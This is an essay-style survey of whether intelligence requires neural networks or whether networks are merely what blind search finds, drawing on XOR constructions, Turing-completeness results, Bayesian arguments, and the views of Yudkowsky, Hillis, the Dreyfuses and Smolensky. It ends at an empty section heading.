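# Whether intelligence needs neural networks, or only blind search does

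## Networks, programs and search: what the question asks

A brain is a network of a very large number of cells, each doing something fairly simple, joined by connections of varying strength. The most capable AI systems share that general form. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, list the GPT, Gemini, LLaMA, DeepSeek and Qwen models among the transformers, one type of artificial neural network. No one designed either kind of system from an understanding of how it would think. Natural selection, which produced brains, involves no understanding. Engineers choose an AI system's layout and training data, but a numerical procedure sets the weights its behaviour depends on.

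This coincidence could mean that intelligence requires a network. It could also mean that networks are what a process finds when it has to search for an algorithm that nobody understands. In that case, a designer who did understand the algorithm could write it as ordinary software. An older view, which dominated AI research for decades, holds that thinking is manipulating symbols, so neurons matter to thought only in the way transistors matter to a spreadsheet.

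### The terms

A typical neural network has input units, output units and, between them, hidden units, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and uses the sum to set its own activity, for instance to 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. All the units calculate much the same function, so what the network does depends mainly on the weights. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Geoffrey Hinton writes that a network stores all its long-term knowledge in its connections and their weights, and learns by changing them.

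A network here is a system of many simple units joined by weighted connections, whose numerical weights mainly determine its behaviour. The definition includes weights because ordinary computers are also networks in a looser sense. Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* that they are very large networks of logic gates. If wiring alone were enough, any program on any laptop would count as a network, and the claim that intelligence needs one would be trivial. A laptop falls outside the definition because its gates stay the same whether it plays chess or adds up invoices, and its stored instructions determine which of these it does.

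A high-level program consists of explicit instructions that use named variables and rules, which a person can read and change part by part. In a payroll program, for example, the tax rate is one named variable, and a clerk who knows where it is can change it without changing the rest of the program. Direct engineering means writing such a program from an understanding of its algorithm.

Where that understanding is missing, search can take its place. Blind search tries variations without knowing which will help and keeps those that score better, as natural selection does with mutations. In guided search, a gradient, a model or a person makes useful variations more likely to be tried. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, measures the error E of the current network and changes every weight w a little in the direction that most reduces it:

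w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Different kinds of search therefore shaped brains and AI systems, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

Engineering and search can also be combined. Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing* describes the "partial programming" of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his language Alisp, programmers write code for the functions they understand well and leave gaps for the rest, which machine-learning tools such as neural networks then fill. His example is someone without a map giving directions to an airport: take surface streets to a freeway ramp, follow the freeway to the airport exit, then take surface streets again, with the choice of streets left open.

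### Exclusive-or in both forms

A very small task shows the two forms side by side. Exclusive-or takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has the output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. As a high-level program it needs one line:

output = 1 if a ≠ b, otherwise 0

The textbook network for XOR has two hidden units and one output unit. Both inputs feed both hidden units with weight 1. The first hidden unit, h₁, has a threshold of 0.5, and the second, h₂, has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit receives h₁ with weight 1 and h₂ with weight −1, and its threshold is 0.5.

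| a | b | a + b | h₁ (on above 0.5) | h₂ (on above 1.5) | h₁ − h₂ | output (on above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first hidden unit computes "a or b", the second "a and b", and the output unit subtracts one from the other.

No single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or. Suppose a unit has weights u and v and comes on when its weighted input exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay off for (0, 0), so θ is at least 0. It must come on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so u and v each exceed θ, and their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ. The unit therefore also comes on for (1, 1), when it should stay off. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain more generally, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, that networks without hidden units map similar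 inputs to similar outputs. Exclusive-or requires the same output for inputs that differ most, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Other weights work equally well. *Learning Internal Representations* includes a version with a single hidden unit. The inputs also feed the output unit directly, and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit cancels them when both are on. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) combines "not both" with "at least one". A person can explain every number in these networks because a person chose each one for a reason.

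Gradient descent could not have found the weights in the table with units of that kind. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 changes none of the four outputs, so the error has no slope to follow. Trainable networks replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve, often the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. (Random changes also affect the one-line rule and the table of weights very differently, a fact on which the argument from search depends.)

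### A short history

The difference between showing that a network can exist and finding one shaped the history of the field. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logic gates in 1943, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a network that learned the weights of a single layer from examples. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed its limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). Layered networks with hand-chosen weights could already solve exclusive-or, but the university course chapter *Breaking Through* points out that there was then no broadly known way to find such weights automatically. Research had meanwhile turned to hand-written symbols and rules, an approach the philosopher John Haugeland later named "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Its boldest statement was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. Its expert systems sold well in the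 1980s but then disappointed, because they were costly to maintain and brittle outside their domain. Backpropagation, which Paul Werbos described in 1974 and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made popular in 1986, provided a way to find the weights of layered networks. It calculates how a small change to each weight in every layer would affect the error. With large data sets and fast graphics processors, networks of many layers began to outperform other approaches from 2012, under the name deep learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* counts image classification, the Go program AlphaGo and ChatGPT among their successes.

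### Four claims

Discussions of why intelligence and networks go together often run four claims into one:

1. The necessity claim: intelligence can exist only in a network.
2. The search claim: a search for intelligent systems succeeds only, or best, when its candidates are networks.
3. The evolutionary claim: this advantage in search is why evolution produced brains.
4. The rewriting claim: once search has found an intelligent algorithm, someone could rewrite it as a high-level program.

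The necessity claim and the rewriting claim contradict each other, at least for anyone who judges intelligence by what a system can do. The search claim is compatible with both. Someone may believe that only networks are easy to find and also that the algorithm inside them, once found, has a clean description. Someone else may accept the search claim but doubt that any description much shorter than the full list of weights exists. The search claim could also be that networks are the only workable thing to search over, or just that they are the best. A single success in searching over code would refute the first version but not the second.

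The evolutionary claim is about history, so it needs separate evidence. Even if networks were the easiest systems to improve by mutation, animals might still have acquired neurons for an unrelated reason, such as the need to coordinate muscles quickly.

*Neuroevolution* (2012), an introductory essay on evolving artificial networks, shows how easily the claims can be confused. It argues that hand-coding everything a human brain can do looks impossible, and that researchers therefore turned to evolution to design the programs. This is a reason to prefer search to direct engineering, but it gives no reason to search among networks rather than pieces of code, and it doesn't imply that the result must stay a network afterwards.

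Philosophers have argued over something close to the rewriting claim since the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "implementational" connectionists hold that the brain's network carries out a symbolic process at a more abstract level of description. A related entry there compares this to how a diagram of logic gates explains the way a personal computer executes a program in a high-level language. "Radical" connectionists reply that symbolic processing was a bad guess about the mind. If the implementational view is right, there is a program to recover from the network, whereas the radical view leaves open whether the network contains anything readable.

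### What both forms can compute

None of these claims can rest on a difference in what networks and programs can compute. Programs can clearly compute what networks compute, because a program can store a network's weights in a list and work through the sums one after another. Almost all artificial networks run this way.

The other direction took longer to prove. The usual standard is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules, and can run any computer program. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) traces the results from McCulloch and Pitts through Stephen Kleene, who connected networks with finite automata in 1956, to Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a network with feedback loops and a fixed number of units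 can simulate any Turing machine.

Bates has turned such proofs into working software that compiles a Turing machine's table into the weights of a network, without training. Each pair of machine state and tape symbol has its own hidden unit, which turns on only when both are present. The next layer maps that unit to the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Further layers, made of gates like those in the exclusive-or network, update the tape position by adding or subtracting 1, and attention layers look up the symbol at the new position.

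*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that fixed-size transformers with a context window (the stretch of recent text they can take in) of order s(n) can solve exactly the same problems as Turing machines with a tape of order s(n). Here n is the length of the input, and s(n) is at least n. The Turing machine simulates the transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens in a buffer and calculating the next one. The transformer simulates the Turing machine by using its window as a queue. At each step the oldest token drops out and an updated one joins the end, so the contents of the tape cycle through the window. If the Turing machine needs t(n) steps, the transformer needs on the order of t(n) · s(n).

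Cui and colleagues object that many of these theorems allow the window or the numerical precision to grow with the input, whereas a deployed model has a fixed size. What such a model can compute depends on how the surrounding software manages its context. If that software only summarises older text, the system has a constant amount of memory. The objection is sound, but it does not distinguish networks from programs, because a laptop also has finite memory. Precision is a more awkward problem. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction stores its memory in the digits of one number, and when Bates built a compact version with standard 64-bit arithmetic, it became unreliable after about eight removals from that memory.

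Piccinini holds that some neural networks do not compute in the sense of computability theory, and that brains may well be among them. If so, the equivalence applies to brains only to the extent that a computable model can reproduce what they do.

### Size, findability and intelligibility

Computability aside, the forms can still differ in size, in how easily a search can find them and in how well a person can understand them.

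A program and a network with the same behaviour can differ enormously in size. One of Bates's examples, a machine that checks whether parentheses balance, has a table of eleven lines. In the compiled network, the two weight matrices that carry out the table together hold 10,502 numbers, most of them zero, not counting the layers for arithmetic and memory. In the other direction, a program that simulates a large trained network includes all of that network's weights as data. Nobody can read such a program or change it part by part, so it doesn't support the rewriting claim.

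Biology complicates the comparison because evolution did not specify the finished brain in full. The forum essay *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* compares the 3 billion base pairs of the human genome with the 100 trillion synapses of an adult brain, and concludes that most of the brain's competence is learned. The ratio, roughly 33,000 synapses per base pair, shows that the genome cannot list the connections one by one, but not how much competence a compact set of instructions for growing a brain could build in.

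The theorems help least with search, since a proof that some set of weights or some program exists gives no practical way to find it. For programs, one method works in principle. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the folklore version, which lists every Turing machine of a given size, runs them all on the training examples and keeps the one that does best on a separate test. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of just 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters. Trying them all at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. Any search that succeeds on larger designs must exploit some regularity in how they are arranged, and the search claim is, in effect, that networks have more of this regularity than programs do.

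Bates argues that compiled networks are intelligible in a way that trained networks are not, because every weight in a compiled network has a known purpose. Gradient descent may produce a network that does the same thing but has its neurons reordered, rescaled and entangled. Since H hidden neurons can be ordered in H! ways, Bates sees a fundamental limit on interpreting trained networks after the fact. The number of orderings seems a weak argument by itself, because swapping h₁ and h₂ in the exclusive-or network changes nothing that a reader needs to know. Entanglement, in which one neuron takes part in several functions at once, is the more serious obstacle, and only experiments on trained networks can show how far anyone can undo it.

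## The argument that networks are needed only for search

The view that networks are only what a search finds when nobody understands the algorithm rests on six premises:

1. The same algorithm can take many forms, including a network and a high-level program.
2. Whoever understands an algorithm can choose its form.
3. Whoever does not understand it must search for it.
4. Search needs designs that improve by small steps.
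5. Networks improve by small steps, and high-level programs mostly don't.
6. Evolution had no understanding.

Anyone who accepts all six claims should expect to find networks wherever search produced intelligence. They should also conclude that the brain's network structure is poor evidence about what intelligence requires, since an evolved brain would probably be a network whether or not intelligence required one.

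### How secure the premises are

Exclusive-or fits the first two premises well. Someone who knows that exactly one input must be on can write the one-line rule or choose the network's nine weights and thresholds. The first premise is less secure for intelligence. The argument requires a program that does the same job as a trained network and that people could read, so a program that merely stores the network's weights is not enough.

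Copying a brain is an exception to the third premise. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, an essay the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, lists several ways to attempt AI without understanding intelligence. One is to scan a brain and duplicate it neuron by neuron, which Yudkowsky grants would eventually work. This does little to weaken the argument, because the copy would get its network form from the original brain, which got it from evolution.

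Evolution needs small steps because it can't plan. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) imagines a simplified world in which an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene is present in 20% of the population, independently of the others, the chance that one individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A part that is useful only with four other rare parts therefore helps almost none of its carriers, so selection can't spread it. Each part has to be useful when it appears, given what the population already has. A human designer can add all five parts at once, or add one now because a later design will need it.

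Networks should offer more useful small steps than programs, partly because a weight can change by a thousandth, while changing one symbol in a program can stop it from running. A full explanation depends on how their fitness landscapes differ.

### How much the brain's form proves

Bayes's rule gives a way to measure how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It compares how probable the observation would be under each:

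odds after = odds before × P(observation if networks are necessary) / P(observation if they are not)

An evolved, intelligent brain is a network. This would be certain if intelligence required a network. If networks are merely easy for blind search to find, the probability is lower but still high, perhaps 0.9, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. The observation is therefore only about 1.1 times (1/0.9) as likely if networks are necessary. Someone who gave the necessity claim a 50% chance before learning anything about brains should raise this to about 53%.

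The result depends heavily on the second probability:

| Chance of a network if networks are not necessary | Factor in favour of necessity | Belief in necessity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% |

The lower rows apply if search is no more likely to find networks than other workable designs. Suppose that ten kinds of design could support intelligence and that evolution was equally likely to find any of them. The chance of a network would be 0.1, and the brain's form would be fairly strong evidence that networks are necessary. With a hundred kinds, it would be very strong evidence. So the claim that the brain's form proves little needs an argument for the figure of "perhaps 0.9".

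However, that support could come from something other than a preference in search. In the 2002 text, Yudkowsky points out that nervous tissue already served the senses before human intelligence began to evolve. Evolution may have reused existing circuits even where a human designer would have built a separate system. If animals already had neurons for other reasons, an intelligent animal would very probably think with neurons, whether or not networks are especially easy to improve. The probability could then be near 0.9 even if the fifth premise is false.

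Counting more brains adds little evidence, because apes, crows and dogs inherited their neurons from common ancestors and so are far from independent trials. Even ten independent origins of intelligence, all of them networks, would give a factor of only 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9. Trained AI systems add no evidence of this kind, because their engineers decided in advance to search only among networks. Their success is better evidence for the search claim, especially if comparable searches among other designs did worse.

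None of this counts against the necessity claim. Even the factor of 1.1 favours it slightly, and any independent reasons to think that intelligence requires a network are unaffected. A single intelligent system that was clearly not a network would be far more informative, since its probability under the necessity claim is zero.

### What the failure of symbolic AI proves

People have also argued that because GOFAI's logical systems did not produce real intelligence, intelligence must need something like a neural network. Yudkowsky called this a fallacy in 2008. He wrote that a computer stops working when someone pulls out its power cord, but nobody should infer from this that a better computer would have no processor or case. A system's failure doesn't show which part was at fault or which alternative would succeed.

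He believed that GOFAI systems would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the Moon, but he said that this belief came from his own view of intelligence. He thought the long record of failed systems did not even suggest it.

That last point seems too strong. A method that can work should fail somewhat less often than one that can't, so repeated failure is some evidence against a method. The strength of this evidence again depends on a probability, here the chance that the builders of symbolic systems would fail even if a suitable program existed. If they did not understand intelligence, failure was almost certain. At a probability of 0.95, the record favours the necessity claim by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The factor would be much larger if the builders had understood intelligence well and still failed. Yudkowsky argues in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*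 that they did not understand it. He adds that connectionists could never make this criticism, because they couldn't explain step by step how their own systems would produce intelligence either.

### Building what nobody understands

The essay opens with a conversation in which someone praises neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understands. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes the network work. He compares people who want to copy the brain to people who want to build a flying machine but know only that birds somehow fly. The builders need a concept of aerodynamic lift, which would show them how something unlike a bird could fly.

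Yudkowsky discusses five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence: duplicating a brain, running the best network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain, waiting for the internet to become complex enough to think, entering a vast number of common-sense facts, and evolving an AI by simulated natural selection. He accepts that duplication and evolution would work in the end, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He does not say the same of the other three. He objects that all five let people put off understanding intelligence, and that builders who don't understand an AI can't predict that it will do any good.

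Twenty years earlier, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis had taken a more hopeful view in an essay on emergence, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*. An emergent behaviour is one that a whole system shows because its parts follow simple rules, as a snowflake's symmetry results from the forces between water molecules. Hillis called it a "seductive idea" that intelligence might emerge this way from a large network of artificial neurons, since engineers could then build it before they understood it. But he warned that the concept of emergence gives them no guidance on how to build it.

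Hillis thought a little understanding might be enough, and used fluids as an example. Physicists had simulated a fluid as particles of equal mass that all move at the same speed on a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, yet the model conserves energy and the number of particles, and whirlpools and turbulence appear in it. The physicists did not need to solve the equations of fluid flow, but Hillis noted that they had to know a lot about fluids to decide which features to keep.

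Hillis's other example was a simulation of evolution he had written, in which each individual's genes encoded a program for sorting numbers, as a pattern of comparisons and exchanges. Programs that sorted accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive, and the survivors produced offspring by recombination and occasional mutation. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient sorting programs. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and if the simulation had failed, he would have had little idea how to fix it.

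This result makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because the search evolved programs, not a network. Blind search evidently can find useful code, at least for sorting. The format probably helped, because a list of comparisons and exchanges still runs after a mutation, whereas ordinary source code often doesn't run after a random edit. The example therefore fits a weaker premise, that search needs a form in which small changes usually leave something workable, and that networks are one such form. It also shows that search can produce opaque results that are not networks.

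Hillis imagined an emergent system as the base on which symbolic thought would run, not as a replacement for it, much as metabolism supports genetic replication in a living cell. In his parable, early apes imitated one another's songs, the songs came to carry useful information, and over time the songs developed into the symbolic part of human thought. He thought an artificial mind would also need people to teach it, as they teach a child. He admitted that he was motivated more by hope than by the probability of success.

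In a 2016 interview for Web of Stories, *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, Hillis said that the emergent approach now worked very well. His Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors, could run perhaps 10,000 times as many artificial neurons as was feasible before, but that was still a thousand to a million times too few. He said that roughly the algorithms people had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s succeeded once machines were big enough and had enough data. That leaves out backpropagation, which researchers adopted widely only in the 1980s, but he was right about the importance of size. He considered this kind of intelligence only one part of intelligence as a whole, the part that recognises a face from many weak clues. Networks have since moved well beyond recognition, into conversation and programming.

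Machine learning thus answers Yudkowsky's complaint, because engineers routinely build systems that work although nobody understands the algorithms inside them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding must come before building. It doesn't affect the argument from search, which already implies that people can succeed by searching among networks without understanding them. People who think networks are necessary would expect the same success, so that success doesn't show which view is right.

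Evidence against the argument could come from someone who fully understood an intelligent algorithm and still found that only a network could carry it out. It could also come from a fair comparison in which search did just as well among high-level programs as among networks.

### How Yudkowsky's statements about networks changed

In 2002 Yudkowsky classed neural networks with search trees and genetic algorithms, as tools that programmers can use without building the rest of a mind. He wrote that people could train them on any problem where improvement was gradual enough for the available computing power, but he did not think such tools could replace a complete system. He also thought that people who boasted that networks shared the brain's parallel architecture should have compared them, at most, to an earthworm's brain.

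By 2008 he said he was "emphatically not" using networks. He said they had not produced real AI in 30 years, but that this alone proved nothing. He also admired a robot that learned to run with a network of about 20 neurons. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the robot's builders knew how it worked.

In a 2023 TED talk, he described modern AI systems as enormous matrices of inscrutable numbers that engineers adjust until they start working. He guessed that building an AI smarter than humanity would take zero to two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

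Readers disagree about whether the 2008 essays predicted that networks would fail or only rejected a bad reason for trusting them. Both readings have some support. He explicitly rejected the inference from "like the brain" to "intelligent", which is still weak. But his comparison with flight suggests that builders would need a theory before they could make much progress, and builders of large networks have made much progress without one. He worried throughout about systems that nobody understands, but he changed his estimate of how much such systems could do and how soon.

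The argument from search doesn't depend on the earlier estimate. If anything, it fits the later estimate better, since it implies that search among networks can succeed without insight.

### Whether anyone can understand intelligence

The premise that people who understand intelligence can choose what form to build it in matters in practice only if people can come to understand intelligence. If nobody ever could, the premise would still be true and networks would still be unnecessary in principle, but every builder who had to find an algorithm by search would end up with a network.

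Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the possibility with four reasons in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

First, claims that something lies beyond explanation have mostly turned out to be wrong. Scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life, and Lord Kelvin was still appealing to a separate "vital principle" in 1903.

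Intelligence also shows regularities. The genes that gave people brains able to chip handaxes needed little change to give them brains able to design nuclear reactors. If every task had needed its own specialised brain area, there might be no general principles to find.

A third reason is the gap between what science knows about single neurons and what people know about one another. A mother predicts her child's behaviour better than the best formal model of the brain does. Some patients with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation in the brain produces it.

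Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point to progress already made. Probability theory and information theory give exact answers to questions that once seemed purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. In the Solomonoff prior, a hypothesis written as a program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. They also mention the chess computer Deep Blue, whose hand-written code people can inspect part by part.

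These reasons make it hard to believe that intelligence is beyond all explanation, but they give weaker support to the idea that somebody could write it as a readable program. A mother's predictions show that behaviour has structure, but she makes them with her brain, a network that nobody can read. The Solomonoff prior defines an ideal for reasoning that no computer can calculate exactly, and it leaves open how to reason well with limited time and memory. Because one kind of brain can do many tasks, it may contain a compact method of learning, even if what it learns is not compact.

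The supplement concedes that a large language model may have no short and complete description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could sit in a thousand places. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one messy mind does not prove that all minds must be messy. Someone can understand what fire is without being able to predict where each ember from a burning log will land. A theory of fire lets people build furnaces, but it is not yet clear that a general theory of intelligence would let them write a mind without search.

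In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that insight would achieve so much. Some systems are "a mass of details", he wrote, and mastering them means mastering the details. He asked how many powerful insights AI would need and how often such insights had come along. Yudkowsky replied by separating the question of whether compact insights exist from the question of whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time. The distinction helps both sides, because the claim that the brain's form proves little requires only that a different form is possible, whereas a plan to build AI by direct engineering also requires that people find it.

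Hillis's essay gives an idea of how many details there might be. Memory experiments suggested to him that people store less than 100 bits per second. At that rate, a 20-year-old who had learned for 16 hours a day and forgotten nothing would know less than 50 billion bits. His overall estimate for an intelligent machine was about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. At eight bits per character and 40 characters per line, a billion bits fill about three million lines. Large teams write programs that long, but those programs don't contain everything an adult knows.

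In the same issue of Daedalus, the computer scientist David Waltz argued that even engineers who knew how to structure an intelligent system could not complete it, because they would lack a science of the knowledge to put into it. He thought writing that knowledge by hand would be too slow and unreliable, so the system would have to learn much of its own structure from experience. If Waltz is right, understanding intelligence would let people choose the form of the learning method, but perhaps little else.

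### Designs that are neither networks nor GOFAI

Someone can reject the necessity claim without wanting to return to GOFAI. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the choice between GOFAI and neural networks was a product of marketing, which had presented two small regions of a large space of designs as the whole space. One of his examples was the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on certain others. It can be parallel and handle uncertainty, as people often say of neural networks. Its variables can also have names, and its conclusions follow from the axioms of probability, as admirers of logic would want. Programmers can write its probabilities by hand or let it learn them from data.

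The running robot also blurs the division. Its controller was a network, but its builders designed it from a detailed study of biology and knew what each neuron did. People can therefore understand a system and still choose a network when one suits the job, and the argument does not imply that an engineer with full understanding would avoid networks.

*Levels of Organization* explains the failures of GOFAI without concluding that programs are the wrong form for intelligence. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine researchers who don't know how computers add. They try to build an expert system for arithmetic by entering facts, such as that 21 and 16 make 37. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, so they need about 18 billion billion entries. A short procedure that works on the individual bits would handle every pair, but researchers who didn't know of it might well decide that addition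 requires endless common sense or a much faster computer. Yudkowsky allows that the comparison is partly unfair to real AI research, but it shows that people can fail with one kind of program when another kind would work.

He thought GOFAI made this sort of error by treating a concept such as "light bulb" as a bare label whose meaning came from links to other labels. He instead proposed five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Programmers would write the code and much of the sensory processing. The system would form its concepts from experience, because he expected even a skilled programmer's hand-made concept of a butterfly to be poorer than a learned one. He also rejected the search for a single essence of intelligence, whether logic or parallelism, and held that a mind needs many specialised parts working together.

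In his opening essay for Daedalus, Papert, who had analysed the limits of perceptrons with Minsky, criticised both symbolic researchers and connectionists for seeking one mechanism behind all thinking. He observed that nobody could learn what a tiger looks like from a theory of how life began. By the same reasoning, discovering that all thinking happens in neurons would not explain the difference between playing chess and falling in love.

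Yudkowsky's layered design is harder to call a "program". People would write and understand its learning methods, but the concepts it learned might be as hard to read as the weights of a trained network. If those concepts consisted of billions of numbers that largely determined the system's behaviour, the design would contain something very like a network.

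## The arguments that intelligence itself needs networks, or needs symbols

In the argument from search, a brain's form results from how the brain came about. According to two other views, intelligence depends on a system's form, however the system was made. In the first view, thinking is the manipulation of symbols, and a network can think only by manipulating them. In the second, much of thinking can't be accurately described in symbols and rules, so something like a network has to do it.

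### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a device that holds symbols, combines them into larger expressions and turns those into new ones. A computer running a program is the standard example. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an operations researcher at Berkeley, repeated Newell and Simon's definitions of "necessary" and "sufficient" in their 1988 essay for Daedalus. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

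Newell and Simon thought that a brain and a computer differ completely in structure and mechanism but share a description at a more abstract level, so the discovery that a brain is a network doesn't refute their hypothesis. An intelligent system that couldn't be accurately described in symbols at any level would refute it.

The hypothesis also needs a limit on what counts as a symbol. If every electrical signal counts, all computers and all networks are symbol systems, and the hypothesis means little more than that computers can simulate intelligence. The version worth arguing about requires symbols that stand for recognisable things and combine into expressions whose meaning depends on their parts.

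Newell and Simon supported their view with programs. By 1956 they had a computer solving simple puzzles and proving theorems in logic. Their later General Problem Solver compared a description of the current situation with a description of the goal and chose an operation that reduced the difference. They also found that people work through hard puzzles in similar steps. This is good evidence that symbols are enough for puzzles, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, since solving a logic puzzle step by step is the kind of thinking most likely to look symbolic.

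### Skill and background understanding

The Dreyfuses thought that symbolic AI had inherited an old philosophical assumption that understanding a domain means having a theory of it, made of elements that mean the same in every context and rules that relate them. Physics works this way, but they saw no reason to expect the same of everyday life. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they described using a hammer as a skill that a person exercises among familiar tools, purposes and social roles, without having to represent any of these as facts. They took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the point that a chair has no absolutely simple parts, because the right way to divide it depends on the purpose.

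The Dreyfuses' best example is common-sense physics. When people try to write down what a child knows about liquids and solids, the rules either take further common sense to apply or become so complicated that no child could plausibly have them in mind. The Dreyfuses suggested that a child who plays with water and blocks for years simply learns many typical cases and the right response to each.

The Dreyfuses explained the failure of "microworlds" in the same way. Around 1970, programs such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could obey typed commands about a simplified world of blocks, and researchers hoped to join many such worlds into a realistic one. The Dreyfuses replied that business or the theatre makes sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns, so nobody can build the everyday world by joining isolated pieces.

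This is a strong argument against assuming that every skill has a theory. It is a weaker argument that no set of rules could produce the skill, because researchers may fail to find rules that exist. The Dreyfuses further argued that someone can always describe a trained network in terms of features, by inventing a name for the set of inputs that turns on each hidden unit, but that training on one more example may change those sets, so the features are not a stable structure of the domain. That seems right, but a description that needs revising after further learning is still a description. Their argument shows that the description would not be a theory of the subject the network had learned.

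The Dreyfuses did not conclude that networks would succeed either. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and they argued that a designer who restricts a network to the reasonable ones has supplied the common sense by hand. They suspected that a network might need the size and layout of a human brain, along with human needs, emotions and a similar body, before it generalised as people do. Language models count against the strong form of this suspicion because they usually interpret ordinary requests as intended without having a body, although they learned from text written by people who have one.

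### Smolensky's level below concepts

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the most exact statement of the network view. It distinguishes two ways people use knowledge. A novice who solves a physics problem by following a textbook is consciously interpreting rules, and Smolensky agreed that a symbolic program models this well. He thought perception, fluent speech and expert intuition work differently. He rejected symbolic researchers' assumption that these depend on the same kind of rules, followed unconsciously, and made three claims in its place.

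The state of the intuitive system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit, and these numbers change according to a differential equation. A common equation of this type is

daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, and f is a smooth curve such as the logistic function. Smolensky's next claim is that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. Finally, he claimed that a complete, formal and precise description is generally tractable only at the level of the units. A description in terms of concepts will leave something out, or be informal, or be only approximately right.

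David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for the past tense of English verbs illustrates the difference in level. A person describes the task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units stood for much finer features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the network learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and went through a stage of producing forms like "broked", as children do. The rule "add -ed unless the verb is irregular" describes the result fairly well, although no unit contains it. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network did badly on some new regular verbs, where a rule works best.

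Smolensky compared the relation between rules and units to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball very well, but the exact laws are the lower-level ones of quantum mechanics. He contrasted this with an ordinary computer, where the compiled code carries out the high-level program exactly. He wrote that it would be a defeat for his approach if networks in the brain turned out to implement symbolic programs exactly.

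He also saw that computers' ability to simulate networks does not settle the question, because the variables in such a simulation stand for activities and weights, not for the concepts people use to describe the task.

Even if Smolensky was right about intuition, the necessity claim doesn't follow, because his hypothesis is about how humans think. It leaves open whether another kind of system could be just as intelligent, perhaps by reasoning explicitly where people rely on intuition. It does count against the rewriting claim, since any readable version of an intuitive skill would be only approximate. Smolensky called it "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. He also warned against treating them as models of neurons, because they left out the position of cells, the variety of signals and much else.

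### A distributed code in numbers

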